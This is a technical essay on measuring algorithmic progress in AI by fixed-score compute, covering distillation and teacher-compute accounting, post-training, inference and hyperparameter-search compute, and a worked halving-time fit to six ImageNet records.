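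For an overshoot of 0.2, about the difference between GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correction is a factor of 2.7 with the Llama 2 slope and 5.3 with the Llama 3.1 slope. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why the Llama 3.1 slope is so low and trust it less. If the slope is too low, the correction is too large. The model then seems to need less compute than it really would, and the corrected estimate may set a record that no real model has set.

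Any interpolated record has a version of this problem, because nobody trained the model it describes. It is an estimate of what the published methods could have achieved, so it doesn't count as a record under the strict definition of fixed-score compute, which includes only published models.

### Using the whole run

When an analyst has only the final score and the total compute, the total is still a valid upper limit on the compute the model needed. Its effect on the trend depends on which models overshoot. If the first model in the series used u₁ times as much compute as it needed to reach the target, and the last used u₂ times as much,

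measured gain = true gain × u₁ / u₂

When the target is the first model's own final score, u₁ is 1 and the measured gain is too small. The smaller Transformer has a u₂ of 5, so the 61-fold gain over Seq2Seq would shrink to 12-fold.

The error can also make the measured gain too large. When the target is a round number on a capability index, the first model to pass it is often one of the largest of its time and may score far above it. Later records tend to come from small models that barely reach the target, since a model that scores far above it has usually used too much compute to set a record. With u₁ = 4 and u₂ = 1.25, the measured gain is 3.2 times too large, so a true 3-fold gain over one year would appear as nearly 10-fold.

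### Why a crossing point overstates the compute needed

Even a perfect learning curve doesn't show the least compute needed to reach the target, because the developer planned the run to get a good final score. Someone who wanted only to reach the target would plan the run differently.

Someone training a model only to reach the target would lower the learning rate sooner. A high rate partway through a run holds the score down, as the networks that all crossed at epoch 31 showed. The Transformer's rate falls with the inverse square root of the step number, so when the smaller model passed Seq2Seq's score, its rate was still 2.2 times its final value. A run that lowered the rate by that point would probably have passed the score earlier. OpenAI also stopped training Rerun before lowering the learning rate all the way.

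They would also choose a different size. The ImageNet results include several networks from the same family, trained with the same recipe and timed until they reached the same accuracy.

| Network | Epochs to target | GigaFLOP per image | Total petaFLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 1.70 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 9 | 3.43 | 118.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 3.86 | 118.6 |
| ShuffleNet v2, standard width | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 |
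| ShuffleNet v2, 1.5 times as wide | 13 | 0.31 | 15.4 |

The larger networks cross the target in fewer epochs, but they use more compute in total because each epoch takes much more. The 2.1-fold saving from the smaller ResNet-50 was bigger because Hernandez and Brown reduced its depth, width and image side length together, by factors of 1.4, 1.2 and 1.3. Compute per image goes up roughly with depth and with the squares of width and image side length, so the smaller network should use about 3.4 times less compute per image. Since its total compute fell by a factor of only 2.1, it needed about 1.6 times as many epochs.

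A network can also be too small, so that it never reaches the target or reaches it slowly, as SqueezeNet did. The best size is in between, and a published model has that size only by luck or because its developers aimed at that score. AlexNet was the right size for its own accuracy, according to Hernandez and Brown, and their tests of larger and smaller versions suggest that ShuffleNet v2 and EfficientNet-b0 were close to the right size too. These two set the 25-fold and 44-fold records, so model size probably doesn't distort the gains much. If a record-setting model is too big for the target, its crossing point overstates the compute its methods needed, and the gain measured up to that model is too low.

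Developers also use extra compute to finish sooner. Berner and colleagues compared two batch sizes early in Dota 2 training, the 983,000 time steps that Rerun used and a smaller batch of 123,000. With the larger batch, the model reached the same skill in 2.5 times fewer updates, but each update used 8 times as much data, so training took about 3.2 times as much compute. They estimated that with the smaller batch Rerun would have needed at least five months instead of two.

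## Counting teachers, pretraining and outside data

Part of a model's ability can come from compute used on a different model. An analyst who counts only the model's own training run leaves out that compute and mistakes the apparent reduction for algorithmic progress.

### Ways to use another model's compute

At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary training compares those probabilities with the one token that comes next. In distillation, a model (the student) learns to match the probabilities of another, usually larger model (the teacher). *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sentence about "the beginning of a beautiful" something. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and smaller ones to words such as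 "story" and "future". Ordinary text would supply only one of these words, so a student learns more from the teacher's probabilities at each position and tends to need fewer tokens.

A developer can also have the teacher write text and train the student on it. Many people call this distillation too, though synthetic data is the more exact name. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote much of the training material for Microsoft's phi-4, and generating it took about 25% as much compute as pretraining phi-4. Phi-4 is an extreme case, but Epoch AI's estimates for all models leave out this kind of compute, along with the usually far larger amount used to train the model that wrote the text.

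The third shortcut is to start from an already trained network, often called a backbone, and train it further on new data. In image recognition, the earlier training often uses a much bigger dataset than the benchmark's. Google trained BiT-L on about 300 million other images before fine-tuning it on ImageNet's 1.28 million, so counting only the ImageNet stage would miss nearly all of its training compute. Hernandez and Brown avoided this problem by training their networks from scratch on ImageNet.

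### DistilBERT with BERT's compute included

DistilBERT has half as many layers as its teacher, BERT-base, and 40% fewer parameters (66 million instead of 110 million). It scored 77.0 on GLUE against BERT's 79.5, which is the basis for the claim that it keeps 97% of BERT's ability. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT took only 3% of the compute that went into BERT.

If BERT took 100 units of compute, DistilBERT's own run took 3, and the two together took 103. So DistilBERT needed either 33 times less compute than BERT or 3% more, depending on whether BERT's run counts.

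The 3% itself looks wrong, though. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 V100 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. They don't report BERT's compute, but they mention that RoBERTa took a day on 1,024 V100s, or 24,576 chip-hours. The 3% is probably DistilBERT's share of that, which is 2.9%. RoBERTa is a larger and longer-trained relative of BERT, so DistilBERT's share of BERT's own compute must be higher. The total with BERT included changes much less. If BERT's compute is 100 units, a 20% share would make the total 120 instead of 103.

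The teacher also has to process the student's training text. A forward pass through BERT takes about 2 × 110 = 220 million FLOP per token, and training DistilBERT takes about 6 × 66 = 396 million. Running the teacher therefore adds over 50% to the student's training compute. The 90 hours presumably include this extra compute, but an estimate based on the student's parameters and tokens would not.

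Sanh and colleagues also tested what the teacher contributed. Their student started with a copy of every second layer of BERT. Starting from random values instead lowered its GLUE score by 3.7 points. Leaving out the teacher's probabilities lowered the score by 3.0 points, and leaving out the ordinary training objective, predicting hidden words, lowered it by only 0.3.

DistilBERT would also set no record at BERT's score of 79.5, which it never reached. An analyst would have to lower the target to DistilBERT's 77.0, which BERT may have passed well before the end of its training.

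### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a more recent case in 2025, in which the teacher, the students and the amount of data are all public. The teacher was its reasoning model R1 and the students were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so the students also had a backbone from another company. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training data at about 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. The table combines the students' scores on GPQA and MATH (competition mathematics problems) with the compute that the 6ND rule gives for one pass over that data.

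| Model | Active parameters | Distillation run (FLOP) | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 5,000 times as much as the distillation run for the 32B student. R1 used about 2 × 37 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ = 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write the examples, also a tiny fraction of its training compute.

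Pretraining the backbone took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Alibaba trained the 32B version on the same 18 trillion tokens as Qwen2.5-72B. Adding R1's compute brings the total to 7.5 × 10²⁴, nearly twice what R1 took alone. The student's total is therefore about 10²¹, 3.5 × 10²⁴ or 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on which runs the analyst includes.

The compute that distillation saves also varies with the benchmark. The 7B student scores 1.5 points lower than the 32B student on MATH and 13 points lower on GPQA. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. It suspects that the gain on MATH is too narrow to generalise, and guesses, with low confidence, that distillation gives a several-fold saving across a broad range of skills.

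### Four accounting rules

Let S be the compute of the student's own run, including the teacher's work in producing its training data. Let P be the compute that went into training the teacher, and n the number of students that learn from it. An analyst can then use one of four rules:

- **From scratch only:** leave out any model that learned from another model.
- **Marginal cost:** count S.
- **Full cost:** count S + P, with each earlier run counted once.
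- **Shared teacher:** count S + P/n.

A backbone can be treated the same way as a teacher. Pretraining that the same developer does on outside data is part of the model's own training, so it belongs in S under every rule.

Suppose a teacher model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is the first to reach a target score, and only barely reaches it. A year later, one of its ten students reaches the same score with 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

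| Rule | Compute counted for the student | Apparent fall in a year | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch only | student excluded | none | How much have methods improved for developers with no model to learn from? |
| Marginal cost | 3 × 10²³ | 33-fold | How much compute does a developer need who can use the teacher? |
| Full cost | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | none | How much compute did it take to get here from nothing? |
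| Shared teacher | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.7-fold | How much compute does each model in the family take? |

A 33-fold improvement a year halves the compute needed every 2.4 months, and a 7.7-fold improvement halves it every 4.1 months. Under the other two rules, the same two training runs show no progress.

The shared rule is awkward because the compute counted for the first student falls each time the developer releases another one, which also changes the fixed-score compute for past dates. The first student's figure would be 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with two students and 4 × 10²³ with a hundred. Analysts rarely know the number of students, since developers don't have to announce every one. If people use the teacher too, the rule should arguably assign it a share of its own compute.

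The number of students does matter to a developer choosing how to train. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. When the teacher already existed, or served many students, distillation beat ordinary training up to an amount of compute that grew with the student's size. When they had to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training was a better use of compute. They also found that a stronger teacher sometimes produced a worse student. These results are for prediction loss in fairly small models, so they may not carry over to benchmark scores.

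Regulators need accounting rules too, because some laws apply only to models above a compute threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting the compute for teachers and data creation but exempting models and data that anyone can download for free. Under this rule, the invented student counts as 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP if its developer also trained the teacher, and as 3 × 10²³ if the developer downloaded it. The paper suggests that the exemption shouldn't cover resources the same developer released recently, for example within six months, so that a company can't avoid counting a half-finished model by publishing it. The proposal makes sense for closing legal loopholes, but it would muddle a measurement of progress because the compute figure would depend on who trained the teacher.

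Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as an example of misleadingly low accounting. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for the model. They object that this leaves out R1, from which V3 learned. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so adding R1's full training compute to V3's would count the same pretraining run twice.

### Whether to drop distilled models

Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate of algorithmic progress because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute of the final training run, and a teacher's compute obscures that relation. Their equation for capability has no term for a teacher, so any help from one ends up in b, the term for the quality of the methods. With their average slope k of 0.168, a student that needs 33 times less compute than its teacher for the same capability raises b by 0.168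 × ln 33 = 0.59. This increase could occur without any new method, and it is more than half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on their scale.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute keeps distilled models in its analysis and calls dropping them unprincipled. It argues that later developers will, by default, be able to copy existing models' outputs, train on their synthetic data, or use them to do research. If the goal is to estimate how much compute the next developer will need to match today's models, an estimate that excludes these methods is based on conditions no developer will face.

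I find that convincing for catch-up progress, and wrong for anything about the frontier.

Epoch AI explains why effective compute is misleading when efficiency gains come from distillation. Researchers often calculate effective compute by multiplying physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, so a twofold gain counts the same as a run twice as large. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, a student can match the result with much less compute, but distillation doesn't turn another 10²⁵ FLOP into a better model than anyone has trained, because there is no teacher at that level. An analyst who puts the 33-fold gain into a forecast of the best future models will overestimate them.

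Marginal cost also assumes that the next developer can use the teacher. R1 is free to download, but Epoch AI points out that the leading companies could keep their most powerful models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. Marginal cost would then apply only to companies with access.

Analysts often can't tell which models to drop. Ho, Denain and colleagues say that laboratories often don't disclose distillation, and they suspect that even OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it came out, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Synthetic data is even harder to account for, because many recent models probably trained on unknown amounts of it and there is no obvious threshold for how much is too much. Excluding every model trained on any synthetic data might rule out almost all new models, since ordinary web text now includes text written by chatbots.

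Some distillation happens without the permission of the teacher's owner. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At about 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to train R1's students. A dataset meant to contain only models trained from scratch excludes a model if its developer names the teacher. If a developer doesn't disclose distillation, the model stays in the dataset and only the compute that developer added is counted.

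Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore reran their estimate with distilled models included, and it changed only slightly, from about 6 times less compute a year to about 5. Distillation may matter less than the invented example implies, or the first estimate may already have included many undisclosed distilled models, in which case we can learn little from the comparison.

### Post-training compute

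Analysts often leave out post-training, the training done after the main run. Epoch AI says it adds pretraining and post-training compute together, but developers seldom report post-training, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says the figures it used generally cover only pretraining. If post-training used p times as much compute as pretraining, the total is 1 + p times a figure that covers only pretraining.

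For most models up to 2025, p seems to have been small. The Institute believes it was under 10% for the vast majority of models in its data, but doesn't give its reasons. Epoch AI also guesses under 10% for o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, assuming OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. For R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, p was about a fifth. Its 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, raised its score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%. A correction factor of 1.1 or 1.2 is negligible compared with the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for a Confident record.

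The Institute names xAI's Grok 4 as an exception that used a lot of post-training. If a model's post-training took as much compute as its pretraining, counting only pretraining would give half the true total. In a one-year series ending with that model, the measured yearly factor would be twice the true one.

Nobody outside the laboratories seems to know how much post-training compute has grown. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing 10-fold every three to five months, against 4- to 5-fold a year for pretraining. At those rates, post-training compute that started at 10% of pretraining compute would overtake it within about half a year. But the reasoning-training rate amounts to 250-fold to 10,000-fold growth a year, which no company could sustain for long. In a later article, Epoch AI says there is too little public data on post-training compute to establish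 a reliable trend.

A teacher can also make post-training appear to need less compute. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of improving the same 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The distillation figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Both versions also started from a checkpoint already trained on a teacher's outputs, so neither would qualify under the from-scratch rule.

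Some laboratories also train reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI says training these reward models can take a lot of compute, and it isn't included in the usual figures either.

### Inference compute

Inference compute is the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. For reasoning models, it partly replaces training compute. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Some of that gain comes from o1's extra training and some from its longer answers, and the benchmark scores don't show how much comes from each.

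Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 41 on the Artificial Analysis index with reasoning switched off and 49.9 with it on, though both scores come from the same training run. An analyst who uses the higher score for recent models, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did, gives them an advantage that models from 2023 didn't have. Epoch AI estimates that the gain from early reasoning models on benchmarks like GPQA and MATH was equivalent to a roughly 10-fold increase in training compute.

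How much extra inference this takes can be estimated for the two Qwen models compared earlier. To run the Artificial Analysis index, the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote about 60 million tokens, while Qwen2.5-72B wrote about 8.5 million. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token,

Qwen3-30B-A3B: 2 × 3 × 10⁹ × 60 × 10⁶ = 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Qwen2.5-72B: 2 × 72 × 10⁹ × 8.5 × 10⁶ = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The reasoning model wrote seven times as many tokens as the older model but did about a third of the arithmetic, because it activates so few parameters for each token. In this pair, the newer model used less compute for both training and inference, rather than replacing training compute with inference compute. But the Institute estimates that the run cost about $38 for the reasoning model and $3.40 for the older one, because providers charged similar prices per token for both.

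Either amount is tiny compared with the training run. Qwen3-30B-A3B would have to run the whole index about two million times to use as much compute as its training did. The Institute leaves inference out partly for this reason. It is mostly concerned with dangerous uses, where what matters is whether the model can do the task at all, and it cites a study in which a working cyberattack cost about $24 in model fees. Leaving inference out is reasonable for a task that somebody needs to do once, but less so for a product with millions of users. Busbridge and colleagues say that inference typically costs significantly more than pretraining.

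Adding inference compute to training compute would require guessing how often people will use the model. It would be simpler to test every model with the same limit on answer length and report that limit with the score. Alibaba has published a similar analysis for its largest Qwen3 model, plotting performance against the number of tokens the model may use for reasoning.

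## Hyperparameter search, failed runs and other experiments

Fixed-score compute counts the final training run, but developers seldom find the right settings at the first attempt. Before the final run they try different learning rates and network sizes, lose some runs to crashes, and test new ideas on small models. All of this is development compute. Write F for the compute of the final run and r for the ratio of development compute to F. Then

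total compute = F × (1 + r)

Even light tuning can take far more compute than the run it prepares. If Hernandez and Brown ran all nine combinations of settings in their ResNet-18 check for the full 90 epochs, the check took

9 × 3 × 90 × 1.70 × 1.28 = 5,300 petaFLOP

That is 54 times the 97.9 petaFLOP that ResNet-18 needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

### When the omission changes the trend

Leaving out development compute makes every model look cheaper than it was, but it distorts the trend only if r changes over time. If final-run compute falls by a factor G while the ratio goes from r₁ to r₂,

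gain in total compute = G × (1 + r₁) / (1 + r₂)

If r, the ratio of compute used for other experiments to compute used for the final run, stays constant, total compute falls exactly as fast as final-run compute. If, hypothetically, r was 2 for AlexNet and 10 for EfficientNet, the 44-fold reduction in final-run compute would become a 12-fold reduction in total compute (44 × 3/11), and the halving time over seven years would rise from 15 months to 23. If r had instead fallen from 10 to 2, total compute would have dropped 161-fold, with a halving time of under a year.

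Hernandez and Brown describe two effects that move the ratio r in opposite directions. Some innovations let a network train stably and reach good accuracy with a wider range of hyperparameters, so developers need fewer trials and r falls. Batch normalisation is probably an example, since Hernandez and Brown suspected that a ShuffleNet without it would have needed carefully chosen starting parameters. Architecture search raises r, because the search program discards nearly all the networks it trains. Hernandez and Brown didn't measure either effect, but they thought doing so would be very informative.

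### The search behind EfficientNet

EfficientNet-b0, the last record in the 44-fold series, came out of such a search. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) doesn't report the search's compute, but the search covered the same set of possible designs as the one for Google's earlier mobile network MnasNet, and *MnasNet* (2018) gives figures for its search.

In the MnasNet search, a small neural network called the controller proposed a batch of designs. The software trained each design on ImageNet for 5 epochs, timed it on a phone, and combined accuracy and speed into one score. It then adjusted the controller to propose designs with higher scores. One search went through about 8,000 designs in 4.5 days on 64 of Google's TPUv2 devices. Only the best 15 went on to full ImageNet training.

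If the average design took 0.39 gigaFLOP per image, like EfficientNet-b0, the search took

8,000 × 3 × 5 × 0.39 × 1.28 = 59,900 petaFLOP

That equals 444 full 90-epoch runs of EfficientNet-b0, or 10,000 of the four-epoch runs with which it matched AlexNet. It is also 225 times the compute of AlexNet's final run. If the whole search counted toward EfficientNet's total, EfficientNet would set no record and show no progress over AlexNet. A fair comparison would also need to include the compute that AlexNet's creators spent on their trials, which nobody seems to know.

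Tan and Le replaced speed on a phone with operations per image, and their program looked for the design with the highest value of

accuracy × (FLOP per image / 400 million)^−0.07

Doubling the FLOP per image multiplies a design's search score by 0.95, so its accuracy would have to rise by about 5% of its value to keep the same score. Training compute also depends on FLOP per image, so the search reduced the measured compute, which doesn't include the compute used for the search itself.

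Counting all of the search's compute toward one result at AlexNet's level would be unfair, though, because Tan and Le wanted a much more accurate network and scaled the design up into seven larger ones. They tuned the scaling on the smallest network and reused the proportions for the others, because they judged that a search around a large network would take too much compute. Anyone can now train the design without repeating the search, just as they can use an available teacher network without retraining it. Training EfficientNet-b0 to AlexNet's accuracy takes 4.8 petaFLOP less than training ShuffleNet v2 to the same level, so at that level alone the savings would equal the compute of a search this size after about 12,500 runs.

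Searches have also come to need less compute. In once-for-all training, developers train many designs at once with shared weights, then pick the ones they want. *DεpS* (2024) reports that existing methods of this kind take up to 1,200 GPU-hours and claims a 2.5-fold reduction. Architecture search may have raised r sharply around 2018 and by less since.

### Ratios that developers have measured

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes unusually full records for its OLMo language models. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, measured the electricity used to develop and train models of up to 13 billion parameters. The 813 development runs used 459 megawatt-hours and the final runs used 913, so r is about 0.5. Their GPU-hour counts give an r of about 0.7.

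The line between final and development runs is not always clear. The final runs include those of six unreleased models that the laboratory trained for internal experiments. Counting these as development runs raises r, measured in energy, from 0.5 to 0.66.

The ratio r was much higher, at 4.6, for the next generation, Olmo 3, a family of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, count 6.85 million GPU-hours for development and 1.49 million for final runs. These figures leave out 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, which the laboratory used to generate synthetic training data.

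| Stage of Olmo 3 | Development (thousand GPU-hours) | Final runs (thousand GPU-hours) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,790 | 1,285 | 2.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,419 | 62 | 39 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 278 | 21 | 13 |
| Training on preferences | 65 | 1.9 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,297 | 115 | 11 |

Each stage after pretraining has a short final run but its own data, settings and failures, so adding stages raises the overall ratio. Some tuning still counts as final training. For one stage of the 32-billion-parameter model, for example, the laboratory did two runs at different learning rates and merged the results.

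*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* gives the development share for the earlier models as roughly 50% of total compute. The 2025 figures show a lower share, a third of total energy, because development used half as much energy as the final runs. In energy, r therefore rose from 0.5 to 4.2. If the final-run compute needed for some score had fallen 3-fold between the two generations, the total would have risen by about 16% under the formula above.

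That calculation probably overstates the compute needed to reach the old score, because much of the Olmo 3 work went into reasoning ability, which isn't needed to match the earlier models.

The evidence for companies comes from their spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) adds two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclose their R&D compute spending. It estimates the FLOP of each company's final runs and converts them to dollars using assumed chip prices and utilisation.

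| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 |

Both the total spending and the cost of the final runs are uncertain in the OpenAI row. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents spread $1 billion of research compute over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. If it meant three, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs would be 8% of it. Epoch AI's ranges for the size, length and hourly price of the GPT-4.5 run allow a cost of anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion for that model alone.

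MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's, but this figure is too low because the total still includes any research on Hailuo.

Measuring r in dollars or GPU-hours also overstates its value in FLOP because, as Denain and Wu point out, experiments leave chips idle more often than a long final run does. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the model spent about 75% of the time waiting for others to generate its answers. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, its r in FLOP would be about 4.7 instead of 9.4. The company totals also include basic research and unreleased models, so they describe a year of a company's work better than the development of one model.

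None of this gives r for a fixed score at two dates. The ratio for new models may well be rising, but someone trying to match a two-year-old score can read papers, copy settings and skip ideas that failed. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments for this reason. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. If they are right, r for an old score falls with time, and the usual measurement understates the decline in total compute.

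### New methods tuned, old methods on defaults

Unequal tuning can distort even the final-run figures. The inventors of a method have an incentive to find settings that suit it, and they often compare it with published results for older methods, which other people tuned years earlier and less thoroughly.

Tan and Le, for example, list EfficientNet-b0 at 77.1% top-1 accuracy and ResNet-50 at 76.0%, and they attribute EfficientNet's gains partly to "better training settings that are customized for EfficientNet". *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports that AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training algorithms, sets ResNet-50 a target error rate of 22.6%, or 77.4% accuracy. The organisers presumably chose a level that well-tuned training can reach. If so, better settings add about 1.4 points to ResNet-50's accuracy, more than the 1.1-point gap between it and EfficientNet-b0.

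In Tan and Le's own tests, quadrupling ResNet-50's compute raised its accuracy by 2.8 points, or about 1.4 points per doubling. An old training recipe therefore makes ResNet-50 appear to need roughly twice as much compute. If the required compute halves every 16 months, one outdated baseline adds about 16 months of apparent progress.

Better hyperparameters are also algorithmic progress, and a measurement should count them. But it is a mistake to credit them to the new architecture and its date when the old architecture could have used them too. Hernandez and Brown mostly avoided this mistake by training almost every network with the same recipe.

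### How much tuning is allowed

The result of a comparison can also depend on how many trials each method gets. Suppose training algorithm A reaches the target with 100 units of compute under any sensible settings. Algorithm B needs 60, but only one setting in ten works, and a failed run uses 100 units before the developer gives up.

| Trials allowed | Chance that B reaches the target |
|---|---|
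| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 88% |

A is clearly the better choice with one trial, but with 20 trials B will usually set the record, because fixed-score compute counts only the successful run at 60 units. On average, finding B's setting takes nine failures and one success, or 960 units. Each later run with the known setting uses 40 fewer units than A, so B's total compute, including the search, falls below A's after about 22 more runs.

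AlgoPerf deals with this by fixing the tuning allowance in advance. Each entry is a training algorithm, the procedure that turns errors into parameter adjustments. The organisers fix the hardware, network and data, and time how long the entry takes to reach a target. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, describes two sets of rules an algorithm can compete under: external tuning, which allows a limited number of trials with different settings, and self-tuning, which leaves no settings for a person to adjust.

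The 2026 version has nine tasks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, an externally tuned algorithm has 49,918 seconds, nearly 14 hours, to reach the target. A self-tuning algorithm gets 1.5 times as long, about 21 hours, which gives it some extra time to find good settings during training.

The organisers of the competition described in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) tried to stop entrants from tuning for the known tasks by adding a modified version of a task for each dataset, sampled from a larger pool.

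The 2023 experiments showed that AlgoPerf's score favours algorithms that are easier to tune, and that a successful algorithm needs a search space, meaning the range of settings to try, that suits the number of trials. A small budget is wasted on poor settings if the range is too wide, while a large budget runs out of new settings to find if it is too narrow. An algorithm's rank therefore depends partly on how well somebody chose that range. Choosing it also takes compute, and the organisers ran tens of thousands of tuning trials to set their provisional best result.

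### Adding a budget to fixed-score compute

Morrison, Na and colleagues use a simple formula for the cost of a result, which they take from earlier work by Roy Schwartz and colleagues:

cost ∝ compute per example × number of examples × number of experiments

Fixed-score compute normally stops after the first two factors. An analyst can add the third by writing C_k(s, t) for the least final-run compute that reaches the score s by date t when every method gets exactly k trials. The procedure would be:

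1. Choose k, and the range of settings for each method, before seeing any results.
2. Give old methods the same number of trials as new ones, with all published improvements to the recipe.
3. Report the best run and the total compute of all k trials.

Reporting results for several values of k would be more useful than reporting them for only one. C_1 favours methods that work without tuning, while results for a large k are closer to what a well-funded laboratory could achieve. If the halving time is the same at 1, 5 and 20 trials, tuning explains little of the trend.

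This is feasible for image networks. Training all fifteen of Hernandez and Brown's networks once for 90 epochs takes about 13,800 petaFLOP in total, so five trials of each would take about 69,000 petaFLOP, slightly more than one search of MnasNet's size.

Nobody can do this with large language models, so analysts have to rely on what developers disclose. In the Olmo 3 paper, Morrison and colleagues ask developers to publish at least one number, r, which is development compute as a multiple of the final run's compute. With r for each record-setting model, an analyst could plot the final run's compute, F, and the total, F × (1 + r), and fit a halving time to each.

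## Fitting a halving time to a handful of records

Once every model that reached the target has a publication date and a compute figure, the halving time comes from the slope of a straight line fitted to the record-setting models. There are usually only a handful of these models, so a single one can change the slope a lot.

### From a list of models to a line

1. Sort the models that reached the target by publication date.
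2. Go through them in order and keep a model only if it used less compute than every earlier one. This is called a running minimum.
3. Plot the base-2 logarithm of each kept model's compute (y) against its date in years (x), and fit a straight line by least squares, which minimises the squared vertical distances between the points and the line.
4. Convert the slope b into a halving time.

With x̄ and ȳ as the averages of the dates and the logarithms,

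b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

halving time in months = −12 / b

yearly factor = 2^(−b)

In base 2, a slope of −1 means the compute needed halves every year. Some papers use natural logarithms, which give a slope closer to zero for the same rate of progress. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of a nine-month halving time on ImageNet as a progress rate of 0.92 a year, which would be 1.33 in base 2.

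A chart needs only the first two steps. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) plots the smallest training compute that any model in its data used to reach each of several score levels on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Ho, Denain and colleagues run the whole procedure on their capability scale, but they count only models within a band 0.3 units wide and fit a line only if the band has at least three records.

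### The six ImageNet records

The table uses the compute figures from Hernandez and Brown and the dates from OpenAI's public list.

| Model | Years since June 2012 | PetaFLOP | Base-2 logarithm | PetaFLOP on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0 | 266.1 | 8.06 | 243 |
| GoogLeNet | 2.30 | 61.4 | 5.94 | 72 |
| MobileNet v1 | 4.88 | 24.0 | 4.58 | 18.6 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 5.09 | 12.9 | 3.69 | 16.6 |
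| ShuffleNet v2 | 6.08 | 10.8 | 3.43 | 9.9 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 6.99 | 6.0 | 2.58 | 6.1 |

The two sums in the slope formula are −25.7 and 33.8, so b is −0.760. This gives a halving time of 15.8 months, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.69 each year. The endpoint formula, which uses only AlexNet and EfficientNet, gives 15.3 months on the same dates. Hernandez and Brown published 16 months, so they probably fitted a line too.

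The date of the first model slightly affects the fitted halving time. OpenAI's list dates AlexNet to 1 June 2012, but the paper came out at a conference that December. Using December shortens it to 14.9 months.

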